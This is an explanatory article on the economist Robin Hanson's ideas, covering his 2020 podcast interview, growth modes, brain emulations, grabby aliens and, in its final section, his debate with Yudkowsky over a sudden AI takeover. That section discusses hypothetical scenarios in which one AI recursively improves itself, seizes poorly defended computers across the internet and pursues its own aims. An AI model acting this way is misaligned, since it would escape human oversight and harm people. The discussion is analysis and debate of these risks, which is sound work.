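# Robin Hanson on Dwarkesh Patel's Lunar Society podcast: the long-run future and AI

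## The 2020 interview and its argument about the long view

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University in Virginia who writes about hidden motives, betting markets and the distant future. Dwarkesh Patel hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, a long-form interview show popular with people who work on artificial intelligence (AI). On 31 August 2020, when the show was three months old and had a different name, Patel published an interview with Hanson called "The Long View". Hanson uses the phrase to mean acting to affect outcomes many generations ahead.

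About fifteen of the interview's hundred minutes are about the long-run future, covering savings, organizations and why hardly anyone plans for the year 2220. The interview contains little debate about AI, though both men have said a lot about the subject.

### Patel's podcast and its name

Patel was nineteen and studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin when he started the podcast, which he then called *The Lunar Society*. His own episode list begins on 22 May 2020 with the economist Bryan Caplan. Tyler Cowen was the fourth guest, Hanson the seventh and Alex Tabarrok the ninth. All four taught economics at George Mason, so Patel may well have found Hanson through that department rather than through AI. The guest just before Hanson was Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology. He announced his appearance on The Roots of Progress, in *The Lunar Society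 with Dwarkesh Patel*, and described it as an interview for a new podcast by a student.

The podcast's name came from an informal club in 18th-century Birmingham. According to Linda Hall Library's *Erasmus Darwin*, a circle of friends began dining together monthly around 1765 and took the name Lunar Society of Birmingham after 1775, once James Watt and Joseph Priestley had joined. They met at the full moon because members had to travel home after dark, a reason Science Museum Group's *Lunar Society* also gives.

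Patel explained his choice of name years later on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He wrote that the club's members were the first to encounter the Industrial Revolution and argued about everything from steam engines to abolition, and that he hopes his show can host similar debates before the next upheaval. He wrote this after interviewing the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in October 2025, so the parallel may seem closer to him in hindsight than it did in 2020. He dropped the name because people kept mistaking the show for a cryptocurrency podcast ("to the moon" is a slogan among crypto investors). He was still using it in July 2022, when he welcomed the crypto executive Sam Bankman-Fried to The Lunar Society.

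### What the episode covers

The interview is episode 7 and runs for 1 hour, 40 minutes and 29 seconds. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Robin Hanson* page lists a five-second introduction followed by thirteen chapters.

| Chapter | Starts at | Length (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|
| The long view | 0:00:05 | 15:02 |
| Subconscious vs conscious intelligence | 0:15:07 | 5:21 |
| Meditators | 0:20:28 | 6:22 |
| Signaling, norms, and motives | 0:26:50 | 10:00 |
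| Conversation | 0:36:50 | 6:04 |
| 2020 election nominees | 0:42:54 | 6:31 |
| Nerds in startups and social science | 0:49:25 | 5:25 |
| Academia and Robin | 0:54:50 | 3:30 |
| Dominance explains paternalism | 0:58:20 | 11:12 |
| Remote work | 1:09:32 | 11:54 |
| Advice for 20 yr old | 1:21:26 | 6:39 |
| Idea futures | 1:28:05 | 4:08 |
| Reforming institutions | 1:32:13 | 8:16 |

Judging by the titles, no chapter is on AI or on ems, the software copies of human brains that are the subject of Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016). Either topic may have come up in passing, perhaps in the chapter on conscious and subconscious intelligence. Other hosts did focus on ems that year. Hanson's own list of his media appearances, George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, includes conversations about brain emulation from April and October 2020. But the first interview it lists on his work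 on expanding alien civilizations dates from December 2020, four months after Patel's episode.

Much of the first half of the conversation seems to follow Hanson's other book, *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), which he wrote with Kevin Simler. According to the episode notes to Foresight Institute's *Robin Hanson*, the book argues that human brains evolved to help people get ahead socially, often by deceiving others and themselves, so people do better when they don't know their own uglier motives. One of the book's examples is conversation. In 2018 Hanson had told Cowen, on Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception (Ep. 35)*, that people talk less to pass on information than to show off the mental tools they carry around. Later in the 2020 interview, Patel and Hanson discussed the presidential election, nerds, academic life, paternalism and remote work. Patel,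 who had just turned twenty, also asked Hanson for advice to a twenty-year-old, as he did with many guests that year.

Hanson appears once in the episode lists from May 2020 to August 2022, Patel's own and Play Podcasts' *Dwarkesh Podcast*. He does not appear in Web Directions' *Dwarkesh Podcast*, which covers March 2023 to October 2026. The lists do not cover the roughly seven months between August 2022 and March 2023, so he could have given a second interview then.

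### Patel's objection and Hanson's answer

The recording is public, but the episode's page has no transcript. The written record of the exchange is on Glasp's *Robin Hanson* (2020), a page from a service that transcribes and summarizes videos by machine. The page quotes the start of Patel's first question and then gives an automated summary, which is a fair guide to the topics of Hanson's reply but does not reliably convey his wording or emphasis.

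Patel began by saying that Hanson had written a few essays on how no significant players optimize for the long view. He asked whether the obvious explanation was that doing so is "ineffectual given how unpredictable the future is", or even counterproductive. For example, someone in 1820 who stored supplies for the people of 2020 might have chosen whale oil, which few of them would need.

According to Glasp's summary, Hanson's reply dealt partly with discount rates. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a person marks down a future benefit when comparing it with a present one. At a rate *r*, a benefit of value *V* that arrives in *t* years is worth *V* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today. Over two centuries, the choice of *r* matters greatly. A million dollars received in 200 years is worth about 390 dollars today at a rate of 4%, but about 137,000 dollars at 1%. Gresham College's *Long Finance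 Spring Conference Introduction* (2016) makes the same complaint about financial analysts, who can make an expensive project look cheap with a very small change in the rate.

Nobody can look up the right long-term discount rate, because few assets pay out over very long but finite periods. The economists Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel got around this by studying property in Britain and Singapore, as NYU Stern's *Prof. Johannes Stroebel's research on long-term discount rates is featured* describes. Homes there sell both outright and on leases that can last for centuries, and the difference between the two prices measures what buyers will pay today for the years after the lease runs out.

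Interest is the same arithmetic in reverse, and this is where saved resources come in. Put 1,000 dollars in a fund that grows at 4% a year and leave it alone for 200 years:

1,000 × 1.04^200 ≈ 2,550,000 dollars.

A fund of this kind goes some way toward meeting Patel's objection, because the saver needs no forecast of what people will want in 2220. The people of 2220 can decide that for themselves, and the saver has only to get the money to them. (The sum keeps its buying power only if the 4% comes on top of inflation. If a great many funds did the same, capital would become plentiful and the return would fall.)

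Yet such funds are rare, and small, repeated losses shrink them the most. If heirs spend half of each year's return, growth drops to 2% and the fund ends at about 52,000 dollars. If a tax takes a quarter of each year's return, growth drops to 3% and the fund ends at about 369,000 dollars, 86% less than it would have been without the tax. The law can also forbid such funds. For centuries the common law limited the time a private trust could tie up property to roughly a lifetime plus twenty-one years. War and confiscation tend to take everything at once. With a 1% chance of total loss each year, the fund has about a 13% chance of lasting 200 years. These obstacles have little to do with prediction. They make it hard to keep the money, so the argument depends mainly on whoever holds it.

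Organizations are the obvious candidates, since they can outlive their founders. But according to Glasp's summary, they have mostly served the interests of the individuals inside them and of those individuals' genes. They have not been a "unit of selection", a biological term for something, such as a gene, that copies itself, so that the versions that copy best become more common. A firm that makes a fortune usually pays it out to its owners, who spend it or leave it to their children, instead of using it to create similar firms. The remedy in the summary is a nation, firm or religion that passes its resources on to itself, under contracts and a constitution strong enough to stop its members from taking them.

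### The fuller argument in Hanson's essay

Hanson explained much of this at greater length in *Long Views Are Coming*, an undated essay on his blog Overcoming Bias. It may be one of the essays Patel had in mind. The following points come from the essay, not the interview.

Hanson treats history as a competition among organisms, genes and cultures to control the distant future, and finds it odd that the competitors act almost entirely on short-term cues. Predators plan for part of a chase. Human foragers looked ahead little further than that, and it took a great deal of cultural selection to get farmers to save grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Organizations today can carry out modest plans over a few years but do badly beyond that. He expects selection to keep favoring longer planning until units that plan well over long periods come to dominate. He calls the day this starts "Long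 View Day" and considers it one of the most important future dates, because a world of such units would at least stop neglecting avoidable extinction risks.

Hanson thinks people can start encouraging longer-term planning now. Each family, firm or religion gains by learning to plan further ahead, so a person can help the world by helping one such group, and the groups need not coordinate. But he does not want people to adopt the long-term plans now on offer, most of which he thinks are poor. He blames this on a lack of accountability. A five-year plan that fails can wreck a career, while the author of a fifty-year plan can have a long career before anyone finds out that the plan was wrong.

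So Hanson concedes much of Patel's premise by agreeing that long-range plans are bad. Patel's question attributes this to the difficulty of knowing the future, while Hanson's essay attributes much of it to planners who lose nothing by being wrong. Better incentives will not help much if the future is unknowable, but they might help a lot if planners are careless. There is some evidence that incentives matter even over short periods. Bina Venkataraman, in a passage that DSHR's Blog quotes in *The Optimists Telescope Review* (2019), reports research by John Graham showing that executives' legal decisions to sacrifice the long term for near-term profits cost shareholders more than fraud does. These executives neglected a future they could probably foresee quite well, so the research doesn't show how much anyone could foresee two hundred years ahead.

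Even with better plans, people would still run organizations, and Hanson thinks people consistently act on short-term views. He suggests that slow-running ems might take charge of long-term choices, or that experiments with culture might find settings in which ordinary people think further ahead. Failing that, society could release some organizations from tight human control and let selection work on them. He points to evolutionary finance, a field that studies what investment funds would look like if they could reinvest everything and competition sorted them by growth. For example, if two funds start at the same size, and one grows at 4% a year while the other grows at 2% because its managers spend half the return, the first will hold 98% of their combined wealth after 200 years.

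Hanson acknowledges on Overcoming Bias that such organizations would be powerful and would want things that the people alive at the time do not, and he admits that this gives him pause. He answers that if living humans discount the future, giving them a strict veto means neglecting it forever, and he fears that this may be too great a loss. This seems the weakest step in the essay, because selection of this kind rewards organizations for lasting and growing, and they can do both without caring whether future people live well. Hanson allows that there may be fights over which direction the future takes, but he gives no reason to expect the better side to win.

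### Idea futures and institutional reform

The last twelve minutes of the episode covered institutional reform and idea futures, now usually called prediction markets. Hanson has worked on these markets since 1988, according to his biography on the podcast Clearer Thinking. In the simplest kind, traders buy and sell a contract that pays one dollar if some event happens, so a price of 30 cents is a public estimate that the event has about a 30% chance. Anyone with better information can profit by trading, which moves the price toward their estimate.

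Hanson would use such markets to make decisions as well as forecasts. Suppose a health agency is considering a screening program. In one market, traders bet on what next year's death rate will be if the agency adopts the program, and in another, on what it will be if the agency does not. The exchange cancels all trades in the market whose condition isn't met. If traders expect 8.1 deaths per thousand with the program and 8.4 without it, the agency has an argument for adopting it. Hanson calls government on this principle futarchy. Voters choose the goals, and markets select the policies that seem most likely to achieve them.

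However, the gap between the two prices may not measure the program's effect. If traders expect the agency to adopt the program only in a bad year for disease, they will take adoption as a sign of a bad year, and a useful program can look harmful. Prices are also noisy in markets with few traders. By March 2025, several crypto organizations and a secretive Indian health agency were testing futarchy, according to The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025).

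In the Overcoming Bias essay, Hanson's first suggestion for making long-range planners accountable is also prediction markets, though he says that few people have tried them over long periods and that they may have special problems. One such problem is that traders discount future payouts. A trader who can earn 4% elsewhere will offer only about 14 cents for a contract they are certain will pay a dollar in fifty years, so the price can't be read as a probability. An exchange could fix this by investing the stakes until the contract settles, but it would have to survive for fifty years with the money intact.

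## Economic growth, emulated minds and expanding aliens in Hanson's forecasts

Hanson has made detailed forecasts of the distant future, although a savings fund doesn't need them. He first wrote up his model of long-run economic growth in 1998, 22 years before he spoke to Patel, and published *The Age of Em* four years before the interview. He published his model of expanding alien civilizations later, first in a series of blog posts, which another blogger discussed in *Aliens and intergalactic spheres of influence* (2021) on 31 January, and then in a paper that February.

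### Growth in sudden steps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to two million years of world output. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has published research on the subject, credits him as the first to do this for output rather than population. Nobody measured output for most of that time, so Hanson relied mainly on figures that the economist Brad De Long had worked out from population estimates. Output roughly follows population when nearly everyone lives close to subsistence.

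Hanson divides this history into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. A mode ends when a much faster kind of growth, at first confined to a small part of the economy, becomes large enough to set the pace for the whole. He fitted the data in two ways, which give these doubling times:

| Era | Simple sum | Hanson's preferred fit |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
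| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The simple sum adds the old economy to the new one as if neither affected the other. To match the data it also needs an extra term that doubles every 58 years, which Hanson found hard to interpret. His preferred fit combines old output *x* and new output *y* as

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*).

The higher the value of *a*, the more sudden the change of mode. The model fits the data better with a high value for the start of farming, which competed with foraging for land and labor, and a very low value for the start of industry, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools. On this account, industry's own doubling time is 6.3 years, and the world economy was doubling only every 15 years because it was still partway through a long transition.

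Hanson turned the pattern into a forecast for general readers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). The farming economy doubled about 250 times as fast as the foraging economy, and the industrial economy doubles about 60 times as fast as farming did. If the next jump falls in the same range, the new doubling time lies between

15 years / 250 ≈ 3 weeks and 15 years / 60 = 3 months.

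The article gives "a week to a month" instead. Hanson may have started from the 6.3 years of his preferred fit, which would give about nine days to five and a half weeks.

Either range would be a huge change. In the 1998 paper, Hanson imagined people first noticing a transition in 2041. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He is less sure about the date. The next growth mode is already overdue judging by how many times the economy doubled under foraging and farming, but a comparison with the growth of animal brains before humans suggests a date around 2075.

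The obvious weakness is that all this rests on two jumps, or three if the change from brain growth to foraging counts, and even those are uncertain. Hanson had just two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, and in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he calls the data on the early eras "pretty poor". Holden Karnofsky points out in *A note on historical economic growth* that modern growth could be the result of continuous acceleration, in which case there would be no separate modes. Hanson tried one smoothly accelerating curve, which missed the data by 10% on average, while his own fits missed by less than 2%. But his fits have eight adjustable numbers each, so they were likely to do better.

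Hanson replies that past transitions are among the few concrete guides available, and that it would be "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". To those who find the forecast too fantastic, he answers that a similar one would have seemed just as fantastic to foragers or farmers. That is a fair answer to incredulity, but it doesn't address the small sample. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century.

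He also tested the fits on data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and output actually grew 37-fold. The preferred fit predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the full arrival of industry around 2060. With data up to 2000, that date moved to 2020, which now looks too early. When the old and new parts are equal, the formula gives the average of their growth rates. That average is 5.7% a year, a doubling time of about 12.5 years, but the world economy has lately grown at about 3% a year.

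### Ems and their wages

An invention that speeds up the whole economy has to affect nearly all of it. Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that even radical nanotechnology would not be enough, since it would mostly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than a tenth of the American economy. Wages, by contrast, make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. So he looks for something that could replace human workers, and *The Age of Em* is about one candidate, emulated minds.

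Making an em takes three technologies: scanners that can record a brain's cells and connections in fine detail, models of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and computers fast and cheap enough to run the result. In 2008 Hanson expected the cell models to take longest. In the book he guesses that all three will be ready in roughly a century. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects his analysis of the consequences to be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and to at least 10% once he allows for the chance that they don't.

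The first em might cost billions of dollars, but Hanson thinks the millionth copy might cost a few thousand or less. If the hardware, power and cooling for one em cost 2,000 dollars a year and programmers earn 100,000, anyone who copies a good programmer and hires out the copy makes 98,000 dollars a year, so people make more copies. Employers who wanted a thousand programmers at the old wage might take a million at 5,000 dollars each. Even at that wage, a copy earns more than it costs, so copying continues until pay falls close to 2,000 dollars. By then, a human programmer who needs 20,000 dollars a year for food and rent can't live on the wage.

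Growth usually raises wages because it takes about twenty years to raise and train a new worker. Ems remove that delay, so the number of workers can grow as fast as the demand for them. A very talented em could refuse to be copied cheaply, but a slightly less talented rival could then take the work. Laws could also limit copying, but Hanson doubts they would hold without harsh enforcement everywhere, because cheap workers would be so valuable that a black market would develop.

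Employers would mostly copy the best workers in each field, so a few exceptional people might account for most of the population. Hanson expects copies of the same person to form clans that share money, legal liability and political representation. Members of a clan could lead very different lives because ems on faster computers think faster. At a thousand times human speed, a one-hour flight would feel like more than forty days, so ems would rarely travel between cities.

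Slow ems could live on very little money. Alexander gives the example of an em with $10 in savings in a world where a year at normal speed costs $100. If the em runs at a thousandth of normal speed, a year costs 10 cents, which a 1% return on its savings will cover forever, though it will experience only about nine hours of life each year. This helps explain why Hanson suggests in his essay on long views that slow ems might take charge of long-term choices.

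Humans would live on what they own. Hanson's working assumption in the book is that the em economy doubles every month. At that rate, a $1,000 investment grows to about $4.1 million in a year. Humans as a group could therefore retire comfortably, but people who start with no savings, land or shares would have nothing to grow.

### The critics of *The Age of Em*

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague and Patel's first guest, listed ten objections on Econlib in June 2016. He was most scornful of the monthly doubling. Hanson bases it on the pattern of past growth modes and on his estimate that a machine shop can produce equipment like its own in one to three months. Caplan replies that an economy has hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to natural resources, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. This objection seems strong, because a machine shop's output only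 shows how fast it can grow when someone else supplies the steel, the power and the building permit. The whole economy has to supply those too, and if one of them can't speed up, it will hold back the rest.

Caplan also doubts that human retirees would keep their property. Hanson hopes that ems would depend on the same legal and financial systems as humans, so that attacking human savings would also put retired ems' savings at risk. But fast ems would live through thousands of years in one human year. Caplan calculates that if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the chance over one human year is about 40%. That assumes about a hundred generations a year, each with an independent chance, which may be too pessimistic if a legal system grows more secure with age. Even so, humans would need property rights to last far longer, in em time, than any have lasted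 so far.

When a reader suggested in the comments that humans would control the ems from the start, Hanson replied that control isn't always easy, and gave the example of how little control shareholders have over public companies. His answer is sensible, but it makes the retirees' position look weaker, since most of them would be shareholders.

Both critics also question whether ems would stay as human as Hanson describes them. Caplan expects employers to copy humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Alexander expects them to edit the copies too, for example by giving them the equivalent of permanent stimulants or by controlling their sense of reward. He thinks such ems would not fall in love. When a reader on Econlib suggested removing ems' self-awareness, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out to do this while leaving the rest working. His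 reply addresses surgery but not Alexander's worry, because drugs already change people's concentration and desires even though nobody fully understands how the brain works. Hanson himself allows in the book for changes that suppress ems' sexuality.

Alexander also thought that AI built from scratch would come before ems. He pointed out that engineers made cars without copying muscles, and that researchers were still struggling to emulate a tiny worm. Ten years later he looks right about the order. AI systems that aren't copied from anyone's brain now do long programming jobs, and nobody has emulated a human. This doesn't undermine Hanson's wage argument, which needs workers that are cheap to copy and about as capable as humans, however they are made. He had written in 2008 that machines able to do most important mental work as well as people would be enough for very rapid growth. His predictions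 about clans, friendships and respect for retirees' savings are harder to defend, since he derives them from ems being copies of people.

### Why humanity seems early

The alien model starts from the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) assume that life has to get through several "hard steps" to reach humanity's level, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within time *T* is proportional to *T*^*n*. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a civilization.

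About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly two thousand times as long. If their planets can support advanced life, nearly all civilizations should arise around these longer-lived stars in the far future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Humans therefore seem surprisingly early, at only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang.

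Hanson explains humanity's apparent earliness by a deadline set by "grabby" civilizations, which expand fast, visibly change the space they take, and stop others from arising there. If they will soon fill the universe, any civilization that sees an empty sky has to appear before then. Humanity is early compared with all the civilizations that could have arisen if the universe stayed empty, but not compared with those that arise before the deadline.

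The model has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from something people can observe:

- The number of hard steps comes from the history of the Earth. If *n* hard steps fit into a habitable period of about 5.4 billion years, the average gap between them, and the average time left over at the end, is 5.4/(*n* + 1) billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12.5 steps. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests 3.9. The researchers use 6 as a cautious middle value for the power in their model.
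- The rate at which grabby civilizations arise comes from today's date. Humanity might start one within about ten million years, so the researchers treat the present as a typical time for one to begin.
- Their speed comes from the empty sky. Slow expansion would leave huge altered regions for astronomers to see. If aliens travel at close to the speed of light, their light arrives only shortly before they do, and few civilizations ever see them coming. The researchers conclude that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

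These estimates imply that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between a hundred thousand and thirty million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The estimates are also discouraging for astronomers who search for signals from quieter aliens, because we can expect even one other civilization in our galaxy's history only if fewer than about one in ten thousand civilizations ever become grabby. Anyone who thinks humanity has a good chance of spreading through space should therefore expect that our galaxy has never had another civilization.

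Hanson relies on selection here, as he does with long-lived organizations. Most civilizations may not want to spread, but the few that do will take up most of the space.

The inference from humanity's date is more disputable. Tristan Cook shows in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* that this inference depends on which of two rules people use to reason from their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, they reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers of their kind who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, they reason as if they were picked from all who might have existed, so they give extra weight to universes with more such observers. Cook finds that under self-indication, there will almost certainly be many grabby civilizations in the part of the universe humanity can affect. Under self-sampling,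 which he says Hanson and colleagues use without stating it, he is about 85% confident that there will be none.

Self-sampling can give that result because it allows another explanation for when humanity appeared. If planets around long-lived stars can't support advanced life, most civilizations have to arise around stars like the Sun, and humanity isn't very early. Cook acknowledges that his conclusion depends heavily on this. Someone who is sure that those planets can support advanced life should expect grabby civilizations under self-sampling too.

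Hanson's July 2022 reply, *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, focused on planets. He objected that Cook's starting assumptions put the maximum habitable lifetime at a median of about 10 billion years, while the median planet lasts about 5,000 billion. He also accepted that a low limit on lifetimes, or a low number of hard steps, could explain without aliens why humanity appeared when it did. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether small, dim stars can have living planets, which astronomers may be able to determine. Hanson did not defend self-sampling against self-indication in the reply, but self-indication favors grabby aliens anyway.

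Friederich and Wenmackers (2023), in *The future of intelligence in the Universe*, raise a problem that better astronomy would not solve. In a universe full of grabby civilizations, most intelligent beings would belong to one and would live much later than now. By the same kind of reasoning, the fact that humans are early and belong to no such civilization is evidence against the model. Hanson and colleagues avoid this conclusion by comparing humanity only with civilizations at the moment they begin. Friederich and Wenmackers see no good reason to prefer either comparison, and conclude that humanity's early appearance should not make anyone confident that grabby civilizations will fill the universe.

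## Hanson's case against a sudden takeover by one AI

Hanson expects rapid change once machines can replace most workers, but he expects the whole world to speed up together. Many people who worry about AI have feared a scenario they call foom, in which one AI improves itself so fast that it soon outgrows the rest of the world. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of this scenario, in which a small team with tiny resources on a global scale finds a big innovation in the architecture of its AI, and the team and its AI then pull ahead.

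Hanson debated this in late 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias. The institute later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's definition of "foom" as a local jump in ability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting gradual change, like the Industrial Revolution. That matches his view of how inventions build on one another, but it is a little misleading about speed, since Hanson's next growth mode would double the economy in weeks or months. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project could make such a jump alone.

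### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found tools that are unusually good at improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

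The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in San Francisco. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have saved the team, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights" that come from a large community of builders and users.

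Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. A better text editor saves an engineer some time but doesn't improve the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that designs better AIs improves the designer.

Even so, recursion does not guarantee an explosion. Suppose an AI makes itself 10% more capable, and each later round yields half the gain of the round before. Its total gain levels off at about 21%. If each round instead yields 1.2 times the previous gain, the AI is more than nine times as capable after ten rounds. Yudkowsky's case depends on something like the second pattern, and the Engelbart story can't show which pattern AI research follows.

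Hanson answered at the time that he did not see why AIs would gain more from past successes than human tool teams do. He gave a fuller answer in a 2023 podcast interview, Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. He said that any corporation is already a superintelligence of sorts, and that corporations do improve themselves, but slowly. People already use code to improve things wherever the return looks best, including warehouses and code itself. So anyone who predicts foom has to explain why one system would suddenly find a much easier way to improve than everyone else has. Hanson is right to put the burden of proof there, but a firm is a poor model of an AI in one respect, because it can't copy its best manager overnight the way an AI could be copied.

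### How lumpy innovation is

Progress is lumpy when it comes in a few large jumps instead of many small gains. If AI progress is very lumpy, a team that makes a big jump may leap ahead of the others. Hanson thinks it isn't, and he explained why in September 2019 to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that most innovation consists of many small improvements. He recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the largest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. He added that big ideas need many small ones to make them work, which smooths progress further.

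His best measure is citations, the number of times other papers refer to a given paper. Researchers have found that if they divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distributions for most fields fall on nearly the same curve. Even mathematics fits this pattern, despite its famous theorems. Hanson infers that progress in AI is probably about as lumpy as progress elsewhere.

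Citations are weaker evidence than the locomotives because they measure how much attention other researchers pay, and a paper that doubles what a machine can do need not get twice the citations. Hanson has acknowledged that his argument could fail if citations follow a paper's rank within its field, because the curve would then look the same however large the top discovery was. A series of small advances can also produce a sudden jump in output. Physicists and engineers made many advances on the way to the atomic bomb, but none produced any explosive yield until the bomb worked.

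Yudkowsky thinks the game of Go showed how fast AI could move. *The Problem* (2025), which he wrote with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and others, argues that AI went within about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of how humans play and overtook them within days. Hanson accepts that this was a lump, but argues that one lump shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often lumps happen, just as one large earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how often large earthquakes happen. He told AI Impacts that the Go programs were in line with the previous seventy years of computing, and that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

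Hanson's case rests on a disagreement about what intelligence is. He thinks a mind is smart mainly because it has many tools, most of them useful for only some tasks, so there is no single secret to intelligence. He suspects that people who expect one are thinking of great mathematicians, whose work looks simple and elegant, rather than firms or animals, which succeed through thousands of small adaptations.

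### One large AI or many services

Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) examines the size of the systems that use discoveries, rather than the size of the discoveries themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that advanced AI would consist of many separate services, such as translating text or testing software. Each service's task would be too narrow to give it a reason to try to take over the world. Learning a new skill would be another separate service. Hanson liked the idea and compared its critics to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies.

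Economists have since studied when firms make things themselves and when they buy from others. Firms grow when work needs tight coordination or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson expects similar limits on AI systems.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, whom Hanson quotes, expected services to come first and a single general agent to outperform them later, because in machine learning, systems that learn a whole task from start to finish had beaten systems that engineers divided into parts. Hanson replied that even the best learned systems have a lot of internal structure, and that larger ones will need more.

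Shah looks closer to the truth so far. One language model now translates, writes programs and answers legal questions, tasks Drexler would have given to different services. But competing companies sell such models, so a large, general AI need not be the only one. Hanson's conclusion depends only on there being rivals of similar ability.

### How fast know-how spreads

Whether rivals keep up depends partly on what they can learn from the leader. In 2008 Hanson listed the factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead. Unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen the gap. It narrows when competitors buy inputs from one another, share technical standards or find out what the others are doing. Early life seems to have wiped out every rival form on Earth, whereas the first farmers and industrialists had a much smaller advantage over their neighbors. Hanson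 thinks their advantage was smaller mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added to it. Engelbart was happy to share the mouse with fellow scientists, but AI projects with different values have less reason to share, especially if each hopes to win a decisive prize by being first. An AI could also seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

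These additions matter because a company can partly choose how much to keep secret. It can publish nothing and use its best system only in-house. It still needs outside suppliers of chips, power and buildings. That dependence limits how fast it can grow but doesn't give competitors access to what it knows.

### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's most powerful example comes from biology. He named two real takeovers in history, excluding farming and industry, and one was by the human brain. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and the two species separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet humans now decide which forests chimpanzees may live in. If a modest change to a brain can give one species that much power over another, a modest change to a program might have a similar effect.

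Hanson accepts that the change was modest but draws a different lesson from it. According to the research he relies on, a human who grew up without other people's knowledge would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. Humans advanced rapidly because they could accumulate discoveries by watching and copying one another. That required somewhat better attention, finer control of the hands and a mouth that can make more distinct sounds. He told AI Impacts that a few such improvements probably carried humans past a threshold, after which further progress came from culture. Evidence of an important difference in brain architecture could change his mind.

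His account explains why no single human took over the world. It is less reassuring about AI, because a small improvement can have sudden results when it crosses a threshold. Chimpanzees lost because they could not copy what humans were learning. If one company's AI passed a comparable threshold, its copies could share discoveries almost instantly while outsiders saw none of them. Hanson's argument therefore depends on competitors passing the threshold soon afterwards. That seems likely if they use similar methods and hardware, but the history of apes is not evidence for it.

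### The estimate of less than 1%

In March 2023 Hanson told Hanania that the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world was below 1%. He bases this estimate on the number of assumptions the scenario requires. An AI has to find a way to improve itself far faster than any earlier method. The method has to work across a wide range of tasks and keep working as the AI becomes many times more capable. The AI also has to turn from a tool into an agent with its own aims, and those aims have to change radically as it grows.

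If five assumptions are independent and each has a one-in-three chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 0.4%. But they may not be independent. If the first has a one-in-three chance and each of the other four is 80% likely once the earlier ones hold, the total is about 14%. Yudkowsky thinks they are closely linked, since he expects a very capable system to pursue goals and its makers to have failed to give it the right ones. So the 1% figure depends heavily on how much the truth of one assumption raises the chance of the next.

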